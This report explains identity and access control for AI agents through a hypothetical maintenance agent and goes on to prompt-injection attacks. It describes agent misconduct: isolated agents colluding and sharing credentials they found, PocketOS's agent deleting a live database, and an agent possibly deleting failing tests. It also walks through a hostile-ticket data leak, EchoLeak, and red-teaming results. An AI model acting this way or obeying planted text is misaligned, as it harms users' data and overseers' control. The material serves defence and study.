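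SI-10 works much better on the actions a model requests than on the text it reads. These requests usually have a fixed structure, so the harness can check them like any other input. It can reject a deployment to a product that isn't on an approved list, or a refund above a certain sum, whatever text led to the request. This helps much less with a tool that can run any command, because its input is also free text.

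### Second opinions and changes

AC-5, separation of duties, requires organisations to identify duties that different individuals should hold and to set access rights accordingly. For example, the person who enters a payment shouldn't also approve it. NIST says this reduces the risk of malicious activity "without collusion", meaning that a dishonest employee would have to find an accomplice.

The maintenance agent writes, tests and deploys code, so it combines duties that many firms would give to different people. If the firm handed the testing to a second agent that runs on the same model and reads the same ticket, both agents may well make the same mistake, and a planted instruction could mislead both without any collusion. A reviewing agent built on a different model, which sees the code but not the ticket, would be more independent, though it is hard to tell how much more. NIST also recommends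 looking across all systems when dividing duties, because violations can span several of them. That advice suits agents well, since the support manager approved the agent's ticket access, somebody else created its deployment key, and neither looked at the combination.

CM-3, configuration change control, covers how an organisation alters its systems. Staff propose a change, someone reviews its effects on security and privacy, and the organisation approves or rejects it and keeps a record. In larger organisations, a change advisory board meets to consider proposals. Reviewers would struggle to keep up if an agent proposed forty changes a day. One enhancement to CM-3 can help by using automated tools to notify approvers and block each change until they respond, but the approvers still have to read every proposal.

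CM-3 also applies to the agent itself. The process makes sense if a system behaves the same way until somebody changes it. NIST defines changes broadly enough to include settings and operating procedures, so the firm could and should put the agent's standing instructions, tool list and model version under change control. It may have less control over the model if the provider updates it on its own schedule. The agent's daily work also alters its behaviour, through the notes it saves for later runs and the tickets it reads, and no board could approve each of those.

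### Where the assumptions fail

| Control | Assumption about the actor | Does an agent break it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AC-2, account management | Its role changes through events that the account manager hears about | Partly. The account can have an owner and an end date, but new instructions or tools can change the role unnoticed |
| AC-4, information flow | It passes information on in a form that software can recognise | Often, by rewriting and combining. Fixed limits on where the agent can send anything still work |
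| AC-5, separation of duties | Two actors judge independently and would have to collude | Yes, if one agent holds both duties, and probably if two agents share a model and its inputs |
| AC-6, least privilege | Somebody can list what its task needs beforehand | Partly. The exact needs are unpredictable, but outer limits are possible |
| IA-2, user authentication | A process acting for a user does what the user chose | Yes. The user chooses the goal and the agent chooses the steps |
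| IA-9, service authentication | A genuine service behaves as it did in testing | Yes, although the check still keeps out impostors |
| AU-10, non-repudiation | Whoever owns the credential decided on the action | Yes under a borrowed login, less so if the agent has its own identity |
| CM-3, change control | It changes things at a speed people can review, and its own behaviour is stable between approved changes | Yes, on both counts |
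| SI-10, input validation | Somebody can specify the valid form of what it reads | Yes for free text, no for the structured requests it sends to tools |

The catalogue already contains some controls that would help with these weaknesses, but FedRAMP leaves them out of all three of its baselines for Classes B to D. These controls include IA-9; AC-16(1), which labels combined information; AC-3(2), which requires two people to approve chosen actions; and AC-3(3), mandatory access control. Mandatory access control prevents an account from passing information it can read to anyone who lacks permission to see it, whereas discretionary access control lets an account pass on whatever it can read. A cloud provider could therefore meet its FedRAMP baseline and still run an agent without any of these protections.

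Adding these controls to the baselines would not be simple. NIST notes that mandatory access control applies only within the system's boundary, so the support desk could not enforce it on a file the agent had already copied to a test machine. NIST also cautions that the more advanced filters under AC-4 are generally not available in off-the-shelf products, so a firm of sixty people would have to build its own or do without.

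## Whose identity and permissions does an agent use?

Giving an agent its own identity is one of the easier improvements for a firm of sixty people, because cloud providers already sell the means to do it. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, ranks companies by their progress on this in its customer guidance. At the bottom level, agents share keys, and some accounts serve both agents and people, so the audit trail does not clearly separate agents' actions from people's. One level up, every agent has a dedicated account and a separate log. The hotel-software firm falls between these levels because its maintenance agent has its own service accounts but also has the engineer's login on the laptop.

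### A borrowed login

Suppose the engineer starts the laptop version at ten on the morning of 2 March to fix the checkout fault, now ticket 4127, and then turns to some email. At 10:04 the repository adds a line to its log:

```
10:04:11  engineer  changed  booking/checkout
```

The log line correctly records that the engineer's login made the change, but it would look the same if the engineer had typed the new code by hand, if the agent had written it as asked, or if the agent had strayed into that folder while doing something else. The FedScoop opinion piece *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* distinguishes much the same cases and calls the result an accountability gap.

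The laptop may hold better evidence, because the harness keeps a history of the model's requests there. That history would help an honest engineer work out what happened that morning, but it is weaker as proof because an agent running with the engineer's permissions can usually edit or delete it.

A borrowed login has the advantage that the agent's access ends when the engineer leaves the firm and somebody closes the account. An agent with its own account can keep its access after everyone who knew about it has left. In Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*, John Fiske, who chairs a discussion group on identity risk at the Kantara Initiative, an industry association, includes such orphaned identities among the risks of agents. But as long as the agent and the engineer share a login, the firm cannot shut out the agent without shutting out the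 engineer, or give the agent less access than the engineer has.

In an August 2026 post on agent identity, NIST describes the lack of accountability as most serious where people must prove who did what, as in financial transactions or the sharing of health records. It proposes giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, and linking these to the person or system that operates the agent. A company can do this for its own staff because it controls both the accounts and the agents.

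A bank or shop that deals with the public has a harder time because it has little control over which agent a customer uses. If the customer has given the agent a password, the business may be unable to tell the two apart. The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, is looking at credentials for agents that link to a user's identity, but NIST says this work is in its early phases. NIST also expects people to keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy, which seems right, since very few people will register an agent with a business if they can paste in a password in seconds.

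### Keys that work for anyone

An API key is even weaker evidence of who is making a request than a login is, because it works for anyone with a copy. This caused problems for users of OpenCode, a coding agent popular with software developers, in October 2026.

OpenCode runs a separate service called Console, where a team can store its keys for model providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Console uses the keys on the team's behalf without showing them to individual members. This is better than copying a key onto every member's laptop, but it puts many teams' keys in one place. After attackers broke in on the night of 16 October, OpenCode emailed the affected users that the intruders had reached an old system it was shutting down, and that keys saved in their workspaces might be exposed. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* quotes the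 email and the company's public posts, which put the share of Console users affected at 1.4%. Co-founder Dax Raad said the breach did not reach the coding agent itself.

Developers then reported spending alerts and charges they had not authorised, often of hundreds of dollars and in several cases more than $1,000, according to UA.News' *Incident at OpenCode Console affected 1.4% of users*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch. The keys were genuine, so a thief's request could look identical to a customer's. Anthropic and Google blocked the keys they considered compromised, which would also have cut off any legitimate agent still using them. OpenAI returned the credits its customers had lost. OpenCode described the incident as a large-scale distillation attack, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, but experts doubted this because nobody had shown what the thieves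 used the keys for. Customers would have been charged whatever the purpose.

Replacing keys is slow. The security firm Safeguard, in advice reprinted by Infosecurity Magazine, told users to list every key they had ever stored in Console, create replacements before revoking the old ones, and update every deployment system, settings file and laptop that had used them. It also warned them not to assume a key was safe just because nobody had misused it yet. A firm that has lost track of some of its agents will struggle to find every key it needs to replace, because those agents hold keys too.

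Agents can also find credentials that nobody meant to give them. Biometric Update, citing an investigation by the evaluation group METR, reports that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, about 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation set up a channel between themselves, and around 700 joined in. It adds that the agents found working Hugging Face credentials and shared the access details. NIST warns that an agent with tightly limited permissions may still find an abandoned credential and use it to gain more. This makes the passwords left in the hotel-software firm's old repository files a more urgent problem than they look, because the agent can read those files however carefully the firm limits the agent's own account.

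A stolen credential is much less useful if it expires within minutes or hours, or if it is tied to the program it was issued to. Under a standard called Demonstrated Proof of Possession, the program signs each request with a secret key that it never sends to anyone. The service accepts the token only with a matching signature, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. NIST says that this can mitigate many kinds of token theft. The signature doesn't help when an outsider's text misleads the agent itself, because the genuine harness then signs the request. NIST (2026) published its final guidelines on protecting tokens from theft and misuse on 15 September, a month before the OpenCode breach.

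### A token for one job

The engineer can delegate to the agent instead of lending it a login. The engineer signs in to the firm's login service and assigns ticket 4127 to the agent. The harness proves its own identity separately, and doesn't need a stored key to do so if the firm uses SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone). A SPIFFE system checks facts about a running program, such as which machine it is on and which account started it, and issues it a short-lived certificate.

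The harness now presents both proofs to the login service and asks for access to the code repository for this ticket. The service checks that the engineer may change the code, that this agent may act for the engineer, and that the request is within the limits of both. It then issues a signed token, which in a simplified form might contain the following:

```
{
  "iss": "firm-login-service",
  "sub": "engineer",
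  "act": { "sub": "maintenance-agent" },
  "aud": "code-repository",
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "source_code",
    "identifier": "booking/checkout",
    "actions": ["read", "change"],
    "ticket": "4127"
  }],
  "exp": 1772446500
}
```

The "iss" field identifies the issuer. The "sub" (subject) field identifies the person whose authority the agent is using, and "act" (actor) identifies the agent. The "aud" (audience) field identifies the only service that should accept the token. The details in the middle allow the agent to read and change one folder of code. The last number is the expiry time, 10:15 on 2 March 2026, written as seconds since the start of 1970. The signature covers all the fields, so changing any of them makes the token invalid.

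When the agent changes the file, the repository checks the signature, the audience, the time and the permitted action. Its log can then show much more:

```
10:04:11  maintenance-agent for engineer  changed  booking/checkout  ticket 4127
```

With this line, the engineer can show that the agent made the change. The firm can suspend the agent while the engineer keeps working, and someone investigating a fault can find everything the agent did for ticket 4127. The line does not prove that the engineer wanted this particular edit. These benefits also depend on the repository recording both names. If it records only the subject, the log line is the same as under the borrowed login, whatever the token contained.

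A token has room for only one subject. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* points out that an agent may act for several parties within a single task. The maintenance agent works on a fault that a hotel reported, follows the engineer's instructions, and reads tickets with the support manager's permission. The firm can issue a separate token for each service, with the engineer as the subject for code and the manager for tickets. It still has to decide what happens when the two disagree, for instance if the manager withdraws access halfway through a repair.

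Putting a person's name on every request also reduces that person's privacy. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, the identity specialist Flanagan (2026) asks what identifying agents means for the people they act for. Inside the hotel-software firm, it hardly matters if the repository receives the engineer's name. But if someone's personal agent compared prices at ten shops, each shop could learn who was looking. Some shops only need to know that a real person has authorised the agent and can be held to its purchases.

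### When one agent calls another

Suppose the maintenance agent now hands the testing to a second agent, which in turn asks a service on the test machines to run the tests. The rule for such a chain is that permissions can stay the same or shrink at each step, but never grow. If the engineer has allowed the work on ticket 4127 to include testing, the chain could look like this:

| Who holds the permission | What it allows for ticket 4127 | Expires |
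| --- | --- | --- |
| Maintenance agent | Read and change the checkout code, run its tests | 10:15 |
| Testing agent | Read the checkout code, run its tests | 10:12 |
| Test-machine service | Run the checkout tests once | 10:08 |

The rule matters because the testing agent probably has its own account. If that account can read the real bookings on the test machines, and the testing agent uses it to answer any request, the maintenance agent can get guest records by asking for them. The testing agent would then be a confused deputy. To prevent this, it should use only the authority that came with the request.

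A service at the end of a chain of agents often can't check what the original user agreed to. *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, a post from Permit.io, which sells access-control products, describes agent A calling agent B, which calls service C. Service C often receives B's credential but has no record of the user's consent unless the designers have arranged to pass that information along the chain.

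OAuth Token Exchange, a standard from 2020, partly solves this problem. The testing agent sends the login service the token it received along with proof of its own identity, and gets back a new token for the test machines. The new token can list the testing agent as the current actor and the maintenance agent as the previous one. But the standard doesn't require the new token to carry fewer permissions than the old one, so the firm has to set that rule in its login service. Under the standard, a service also bases its decision on the token's main fields and the current actor, and treats earlier actors as information only. The test machines could therefore log the full chain, but they would not refuse a request because of an untrustworthy agent earlier in the chain.

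Other standards cover other parts of the problem, and a firm would need several of them together.

| Standard | What it provides | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SPIFFE | Proof of which program is making a request, with no stored key | What the program may do, and for whom. Two copies of an agent on different tickets may have the same identity |
| OAuth Token Exchange | A token with both the user and the agent, and a record of earlier agents | Whether permissions shrink along the chain |
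| Rich Authorization Requests | Detailed permissions, such as one folder or one payment of a fixed sum, in place of a broad label such as "write" | Who works out the right details for a task. Each service also has to support them |
| Transaction Tokens | A way to carry the user's identity and the limits of the original request through a chain of services | Chains that leave the organisation, since the design is for services that already trust each other |

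The sample token combines the second and third of these and uses SPIFFE for the agent's half of the request. NIST's August post said that work on Transaction Tokens was still exploring ways to pass limits along a chain. Many services offer only broad permissions. A group at the OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used login standard, told NIST that people and agents expect fine-grained answers from identity systems that are still maturing. If the hotel-software firm's repository accepts only "read" and "write" for a whole project, it can't enforce the sample token's folder limit, so the harness would have to.

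### Why good identity does not keep an agent to its task

Suppose the firm gets all of this right, so the agent has its own identity, its token expires after fifteen minutes, and every log shows both names. At 10:09, two tests fail. The agent can correct the date calculation or delete the tests. The token permits either, because both are changes to the checkout folder.

Access control systems generally store permissions as combinations of an identity, an action and a resource, often bundled into roles such as "developer". These permissions don't capture the purpose of a task, which may involve many resources in an unplanned order, and the same action may serve that purpose or defeat it. Employees normally use their judgement to fill this gap, but Pankit Desai, co-founder of the security company Sequretek, warns in PCQuest's *From human users to AI agents* that organisations cannot assume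 agents will do the same. Desai adds that access is hard to define for a single task, so agents often get broader permissions when someone first connects them.

For some tasks, it is clear in advance what access an agent needs. The FedScoop piece gives the example of a purchasing specialist who can open several document stores and asks an agent to summarise the files in one of them. That agent needs to read only those files. The access needed to fix a fault is harder to predict. If the wrong checkout date turns out to come from a calendar library that all the firm's products share, an agent with a token for only the checkout folder can't make the correct repair.

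The firm could start the agent with narrow access and let it request more, but each request then needs a decision. If the login service grants every request, the agent's access is no longer limited, and if it refers every request to the engineer, the engineer will sooner or later approve without reading. Booth and colleagues ask how an agent might convey the intent of its actions, which would give the login service a basis for deciding. An accurate statement of intent would help with ordinary mistakes. But the same model produces both the statement and the request, so a planted instruction that changes what the agent does can also change its explanation.

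Limits are better based on information that the model can't influence. The support desk knows which hotel sent ticket 4127 because the hotel had to log in. Ordinary code can use that fact to issue a token for that hotel's tickets only, and nothing written in the ticket can widen the token's scope. Under this rule, the agent could not have found the screenshot from Porto that it sent to Leeds. The same code can allow one deployment per ticket, or leave deletion out of the token altogether, since hardly any fault report requires it. These limits are coarser than the task, and the agent could still delete the failing tests, but they cap the damage it can do.

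Information that an agent combines from several sources remains difficult to handle. Booth and colleagues ask how to judge its sensitivity and whether the user may see it. Suppose the engineer is allowed to see each hotel's fault history, and the agent makes a table ranking all the firm's customers by number of complaints. The sales director might want to keep that table from a competitor, but no permission covers it because it did not exist until the agent made it.

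Task limits also go out of date. Fiske's group at Kantara calls it "identity drift" when an agent's abilities grow but its authorisation and trust level stay the same. For example, a new model with the same permissions may be able to use a command line in ways the old one could not. AWS notes that drift is common even at its second level, where agents have their own accounts and narrow initial permissions.

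### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The deletion of PocketOS's live database in April 2026 shows how several such weaknesses combine. PocketOS kept the database with Railway, a cloud hosting company. Its coding agent had a Railway token with broader permissions than PocketOS believed, including permission to delete stored data. The agent deleted the database in nine seconds with one request to Railway. The backups were on the same volume (virtual disk), so the request deleted them too.

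If the token had named both the agent and the developer, PocketOS would have had a clear record of who deleted the database, but the deletion would still have gone through. A short expiry would not have prevented it either, because the deletion took nine seconds and even a fifteen-minute token would have allowed it. A more careful check by Railway would not have stopped it, because the token was valid and covered the request.

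A narrower token would have stopped the deletion, but PocketOS thought its token was already narrower than it was. Least privilege depends on people knowing what a credential can do, and they tend to assume it can do only what they created it for. The hotel-software firm could easily make the same mistake with its two-year-old deployment key. One precaution is to use each new token on a disposable copy of the system to try things it should not be able to do. This takes perhaps an hour and would be worth doing for any token an agent can reach.

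The backups are a separate failure. Long before agents, most advice on backups was to keep a copy where a single accident can't destroy it. For an agent, that means a copy its credentials can't delete, ideally under a different account.

Railway later introduced a soft delete, which keeps deleted data recoverable for 48 hours. This is arguably the most useful of the changes, because it works regardless of who sends the request or why, and does not depend on predicting what the agent will do. But a firm that loses an archive on Friday evening and notices on Monday morning is too late to recover it. A soft delete also does not protect against leaks, or against an agent that fills a database with wrong values without deleting anything.

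A human developer with the same token could have sent the same request, so the PocketOS case supports the view that following the old advice to know what tokens allow and keep backups separate would have been enough. NIST's August post similarly says that most of these problems have troubled identity systems for decades. But it also predicts that agents will make them worse, because an agent with a broad instruction will try many routes to its goal very quickly. A developer who isn't sure which database they are looking at can stop and ask a colleague. An agent may do the same if its harness or instructions prompt it to, but a firm can't count on that.

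### NIST's project and its ten tenets

NIST has been working on agent identity through its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example security systems from commercial products. The project began with a concept paper by Booth and colleagues, which was open for comment from 5 February to 2 April 2026. They asked, among other things, whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for a task, whether to tie it to particular hardware, and how to handle authority when an agent acts for someone else. They planned to focus on agents inside companies, where an organisation controls both the agent and the systems it uses.

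Around 650 responses arrived, most with dozens of pages attached. At a conference in the autumn, NIST's Ryan Galluzzo said that standards are normally "in a much more mature place" when the centre starts this sort of project. According to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, he also said that respondents disagreed on whether standards should evolve or start afresh, with more favouring evolution. NIST decided to cover consumer uses as well as company ones.

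On 27 October 2026, Booth, Fisher, Galluzzo and Tom Clancy of the research organisation MITRE published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises their combined requirements. The table applies those requirements to the maintenance agent and compares them with current standards.

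| What the tenets require | At the hotel-software firm | How far current standards go |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each agent has an accountable identity, separate from the people and systems it works for | The laptop version stops using the engineer's login | Most of the way, for a company's own agents |
| Each agent is traceable to whoever launched it | Tokens carry the engineer's name as well as the agent's | Good for one step, patchy along a chain |
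| Access is minimal, temporary and revocable | A token for one ticket replaces the two-year-old key | Expiry is easy. Minimal access depends on knowing what the task needs |
| People become involved when the stakes rise | The engineer has to approve any deletion | There may be no standard for when and how to ask |
| What an agent is permitted to do stays separate from what it decides to try | The login service and repository apply fixed rules, whatever the model requests | Well for structured requests, badly for a tool that runs any command |
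| The agent's actions go into a record that it cannot alter and that reveals tampering | Logs sit outside the agent's reach | Each service can keep such a log, but joining them up is harder |

Separating permission from decision is probably the most important requirement in the table, for the same reason that a harness needs at least one control outside the model. NIST states that "guardrails alone are insufficient", where guardrails are safety measures built into or around the model's behaviour. NIST also treats the tenets as a set. Stopping a confused deputy, for instance, requires delegation, least privilege, the separation of policy from the agent's choices, and access decisions that always give the same answer to the same request. An organisation that adopted only the tenet on separate identities would get much better logs but little extra protection.

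How strictly to apply the tenets depends on the risk, including what data and tools the agent can use and where it runs. This leaves much to each organisation's judgement, as existing frameworks do. An agent that can replace the software on live servers needs a tamper-evident log, but one that books meeting rooms may not.

NIST acknowledges that today's standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet, and Biometric Update reports that the project is meant to close the gap. A firm could turn off the laptop agent's use of the engineer's login today. It could also give every agent its own short-lived identity this month, a measure that the Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) also proposes. Limits that follow a task through several agents are much further off. Some of the difficulty lies outside standards, because nobody has a reliable way to write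 down what a task permits.

The project's final product will be a practice guide with example systems and lessons from the laboratory. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* invites comments on a rolling basis, and the centre has released a summary of the responses to the concept paper. In September it outlined a demonstration of agent identity in software development and deployment, which is close to the maintenance agent's work. The concept paper left agents from untrusted outside sources to a later stage, so a hotel chain that wants its own agent to file fault reports may have to wait longer for guidance.

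## Why can an outsider's text steer an agent that has valid permissions?

A token can show which agent made a request and on whose behalf, but the request still comes from a model, and anyone whose text reaches the model can influence what it requests. Prompt injection, a term from 2022, means text placed in material an agent reads that the agent then follows as an instruction. In direct injection, the attacker types the text into a chatbot. The bigger worry with agents is indirect injection, where the attacker doesn't need an account with the agent because they can leave the text in an email, a web page or a support ticket for it to read.

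### One stream of text

The maintenance agent's harness stores the conversation as a list of messages, each marked with its origin, such as the firm's standing instructions, the engineer's request or the result of a tool call. Before each call to the model, the harness joins the list into a single string, as Costa, Köpf and colleagues explain in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). The model then predicts what text should come next. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, points out in his post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025) that nothing inside the model separates instructions from data.

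Developers can train a model to give the firm's instructions more weight than tool results. This training has improved a lot, but it only makes the model less likely to follow a planted instruction.

It is also hard in principle to separate the instructions an agent should follow from those it should ignore, because legitimate support tickets contain many requests. "Please send the corrected invoice to our accountant" is an instruction from an outsider, and the agent should probably act on it. An agent that ignored every request in a ticket would be useless for support work. The model therefore has to distinguish requests that belong to the task from those that don't, and an attacker tries to write one that appears to belong.

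### A hostile ticket, check by check

Suppose a thief buys a guesthouse's stolen password for a firm's support desk and files a ticket saying that the guesthouse's invoices show the wrong city tax. The first two paragraphs describe the fault convincingly. In the third, worded like the firm's own troubleshooting notes, the thief writes that diagnosing the fault requires recent invoices from other hotels, and that the reply should include them. The model handling the ticket treats this request as part of its task.

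| Step | Check | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The thief files the ticket | The support desk checks the guesthouse's login | Passes. The password is genuine, and a ticket may contain any text |
| The model requests a search for other hotels' invoices | The harness checks its rules, and the support desk checks the agent's token | Passes. The agent searches old tickets every day |
| The harness downloads three invoices | The support desk checks the token again | Passes. "Read tickets" includes attachments |
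| The harness posts a reply with the invoices attached | The support desk checks for permission to post replies | Passes. The reply goes to the hotel that filed the ticket |
| The support desk writes its log | None | The log correctly shows the maintenance agent reading tickets and replying to one |

The guesthouse's login opens only the guesthouse's tickets, so the support desk would have refused a direct request from the thief for another hotel's invoices. The thief gets three of them through the agent because each check only compares the agent's request with the agent's permissions, regardless of where the idea for the request came from. Limiting the agent's searches to the hotel that filed the ticket would have stopped the leak.

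The model might also have refused. Many current models would spot a ticket as crude as this one, and the experiments below are meant to measure how often.

### Hardy's compiler

The computer architect Norm Hardy named the confused deputy problem in his 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, using a story from Tymshare, a company where he had worked that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that turns source code into software, and name a file to receive its debugging notes. Tymshare also wanted statistics on how people used the compiler, so the compiler had permission to write files in its own folder, which held both the statistics file and the company's billing records.

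A customer learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write its debugging notes there. The compiler had permission to write in that folder, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records, which the customer could not have done directly.

Hardy finds no obvious culprit. The compiler's code was correct when written and became unsafe only when someone added the extra permission. He argues that the compiler "serves two masters" and has no way to keep their authority apart. It was supposed to use Tymshare's authority for the statistics and the customer's for the debugging notes, but the operating system checked only whether the compiler had permission from either source.

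Hardy's solution was the capability, an object that identifies a file and grants the right to use it. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would supply one for the debugging notes. A customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to give the compiler.

The maintenance agent also serves more than one party, since it works for the firm, with the firm's access, on a problem that a hotel describes. A token that opens only the reporting hotel's tickets works much like Hardy's capability, because the authority to search comes from the hotel with the problem. The comparison is weaker for the agent's other work. Programmers could at least list the places where the compiler wrote a file, though Hardy complains that even this didn't show them what to do, but nobody can list everything a model might request after reading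 a ticket. David C therefore calls models "inherently confusable" deputies, and argues that because designers can't eliminate the confusion, they should limit the damage it does.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a way to steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's email and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack. The attacker sends an employee an ordinary-looking email that contains instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asks Copilot a work question, it gathers relevant material, including the attacker's email, and follows the instructions. Its answer then includes a link to an online image, with confidential text from the employee's files in the image's address. When the employee's software tries to load the image, it sends that address, and the stolen text, towards the attacker.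 The employee doesn't have to open the email or click on anything.

Microsoft had protections against this. A filter looked for injected instructions, but the researchers worded the email as a normal message to a colleague. Copilot removed outside links from its answers but missed one way of writing them. The software loaded images only from approved addresses, but an approved Microsoft service could fetch content from elsewhere. Copilot had permission to read the files because the employee did.

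Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, before the flaw became public that June, and customers didn't have to do anything. Reddy and Gujral describe it as the first known use of prompt injection to extract data from an AI system in commercial service. The only known use was by the researchers who found the flaw, and Microsoft found no sign of an attack on customers. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). That paper also covers ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. In that case the data left from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its staff's computers might have seen nothing. OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak in August 2025.

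### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Reddy and Gujral list input validation (SP 800-53 control SI-10) among the safeguards that the EchoLeak email got past. Security staff have good reason to trust this control, because a similar approach nearly ended SQL injection, a database attack almost thirty years old.

SQL is the language programs use to send commands to a database. An SQL injection attack works when a website pastes a visitor's text into a command. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command and the text separately, so that the text cannot change the command's structure.

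SQL injection has a complete fix because a database has strict rules about what counts as a command, which a model lacks. A harness can put a ticket between markers and tell the model that everything between them is only data, but this explanation is more text in the same string. David C's post warns that prompt injection may therefore never have a complete fix. It also cautions against relying on filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword a request in endless ways.

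### Tests with old attacks and new ones

In January 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which reports an early government test of how easily outsiders can take over an agent. The test used AgentDojo, a public test system from ETH Zurich that simulates tools for office work, travel, Slack messaging and banking. In each scenario, an agent working on a legitimate task encounters planted text that tries to make it do something else. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to such attacks.

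The strongest attack already in AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks for this model using some of the office tasks, then tried them on office tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which had not been used to write them. For five harmful tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to a full ransom attack, the average success rate was 57% on a single try and 80% over 25 tries. The model and the percentages are long out of date, but the gap between 11% and 81% shows that testing with known attacks may reveal little about new ones.

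Nine months later, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere found the same gap in published defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The table leaves out the defences that were meant to stop users from misusing a model.

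| Type of defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | Marks which text to trust, or repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95%, against about 1% for AgentDojo's fixed attacks |
| Training | Trains the model on examples of injections | 96% for Meta SecAlign, against 2% for fixed attacks |
| Filters | A separate model looks for injections | Above 90% for three filters, 71% for a fourth |
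| Hidden checks | Runs the agent again on a dummy task and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

The successful texts often looked harmless. One that got past a filter read like a note on company policy about recording calendar changes. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one layer, since they stop careless attackers. But the results cast doubt on one of Reddy and Gujral's main suggestions after EchoLeak, marking outside text so that the model does not follow instructions in it.

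On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while human attackers in an online competition together succeeded in all of them.

### The public competition

The security company Gray Swan ran a larger competition with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several AI developers. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. The 41 scenarios covered agents that use business tools, write code or operate a computer screen. In most of them, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no hint of it. In one scenario, the attacker had to make an agent that summarises a user's urgent emails mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

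Participants' attacks succeeded 8,648 times, and at least once against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attack worked on Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted. Attacks that worked on Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks that worked on weak models rarely worked on strong ones. One template, which presented the agent's situation as a simulation with a control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with small changes.

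Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which is more than most real attackers would know. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for one-step attacks of this kind. But participants got only one planted text per conversation, and most were presumably less skilled or patient than a professional criminal. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* highlights sharp differences between models, which did not follow capability in any simple way. A buyer therefore can't assume that a more capable model is safer to connect to a support desk.

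### Stronger models, stronger attackers

Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection. Models have improved quickly in the meantime. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports July benchmark results in which attackers with 15 attempts beat Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, Muse Spark in 16.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 20.0%. The route of the attack also matters. In OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, the failure rate was about 0.05% for attacks through the chat window and 3.77% for those hidden in content that agents process, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The two tests used different attacks, so the rates are only roughly comparable.

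The security writer Bruce Schneier said of the July figures that preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case, but that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) still advises against using agents where an injection could do irreversible damage, even though it discusses a system that had withstood 6,000 attempts.

A Google DeepMind study from November 2026, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues), supports that caution. It reports that recent Gemini models and some Claude models now fail less than 1% of the time against attacks carried over from the Gray Swan competition. The study then used AI agents as the attackers. Sixteen agents, working in eight pairs, had 20 tries each and shared notes and rankings of their best attempts. Each of the 100 scenarios gave the target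 model tools from two unrelated fields. In one, a user books a tutoring session, and the planted text has to make the model enter specific blood-pressure and heart-rate readings in a health record.

When Google's Gemini 4 Argon ran the attackers, it also withstood the attack as a target in 66 of the 100 scenarios. The other six target models each withstood it in between 1 and 10. When weaker Gemini models ran the attackers, they almost never beat Gemini 4 Argon within 150 tries. A model's measured resistance therefore depends heavily on the attacker, and attackers will get better models.

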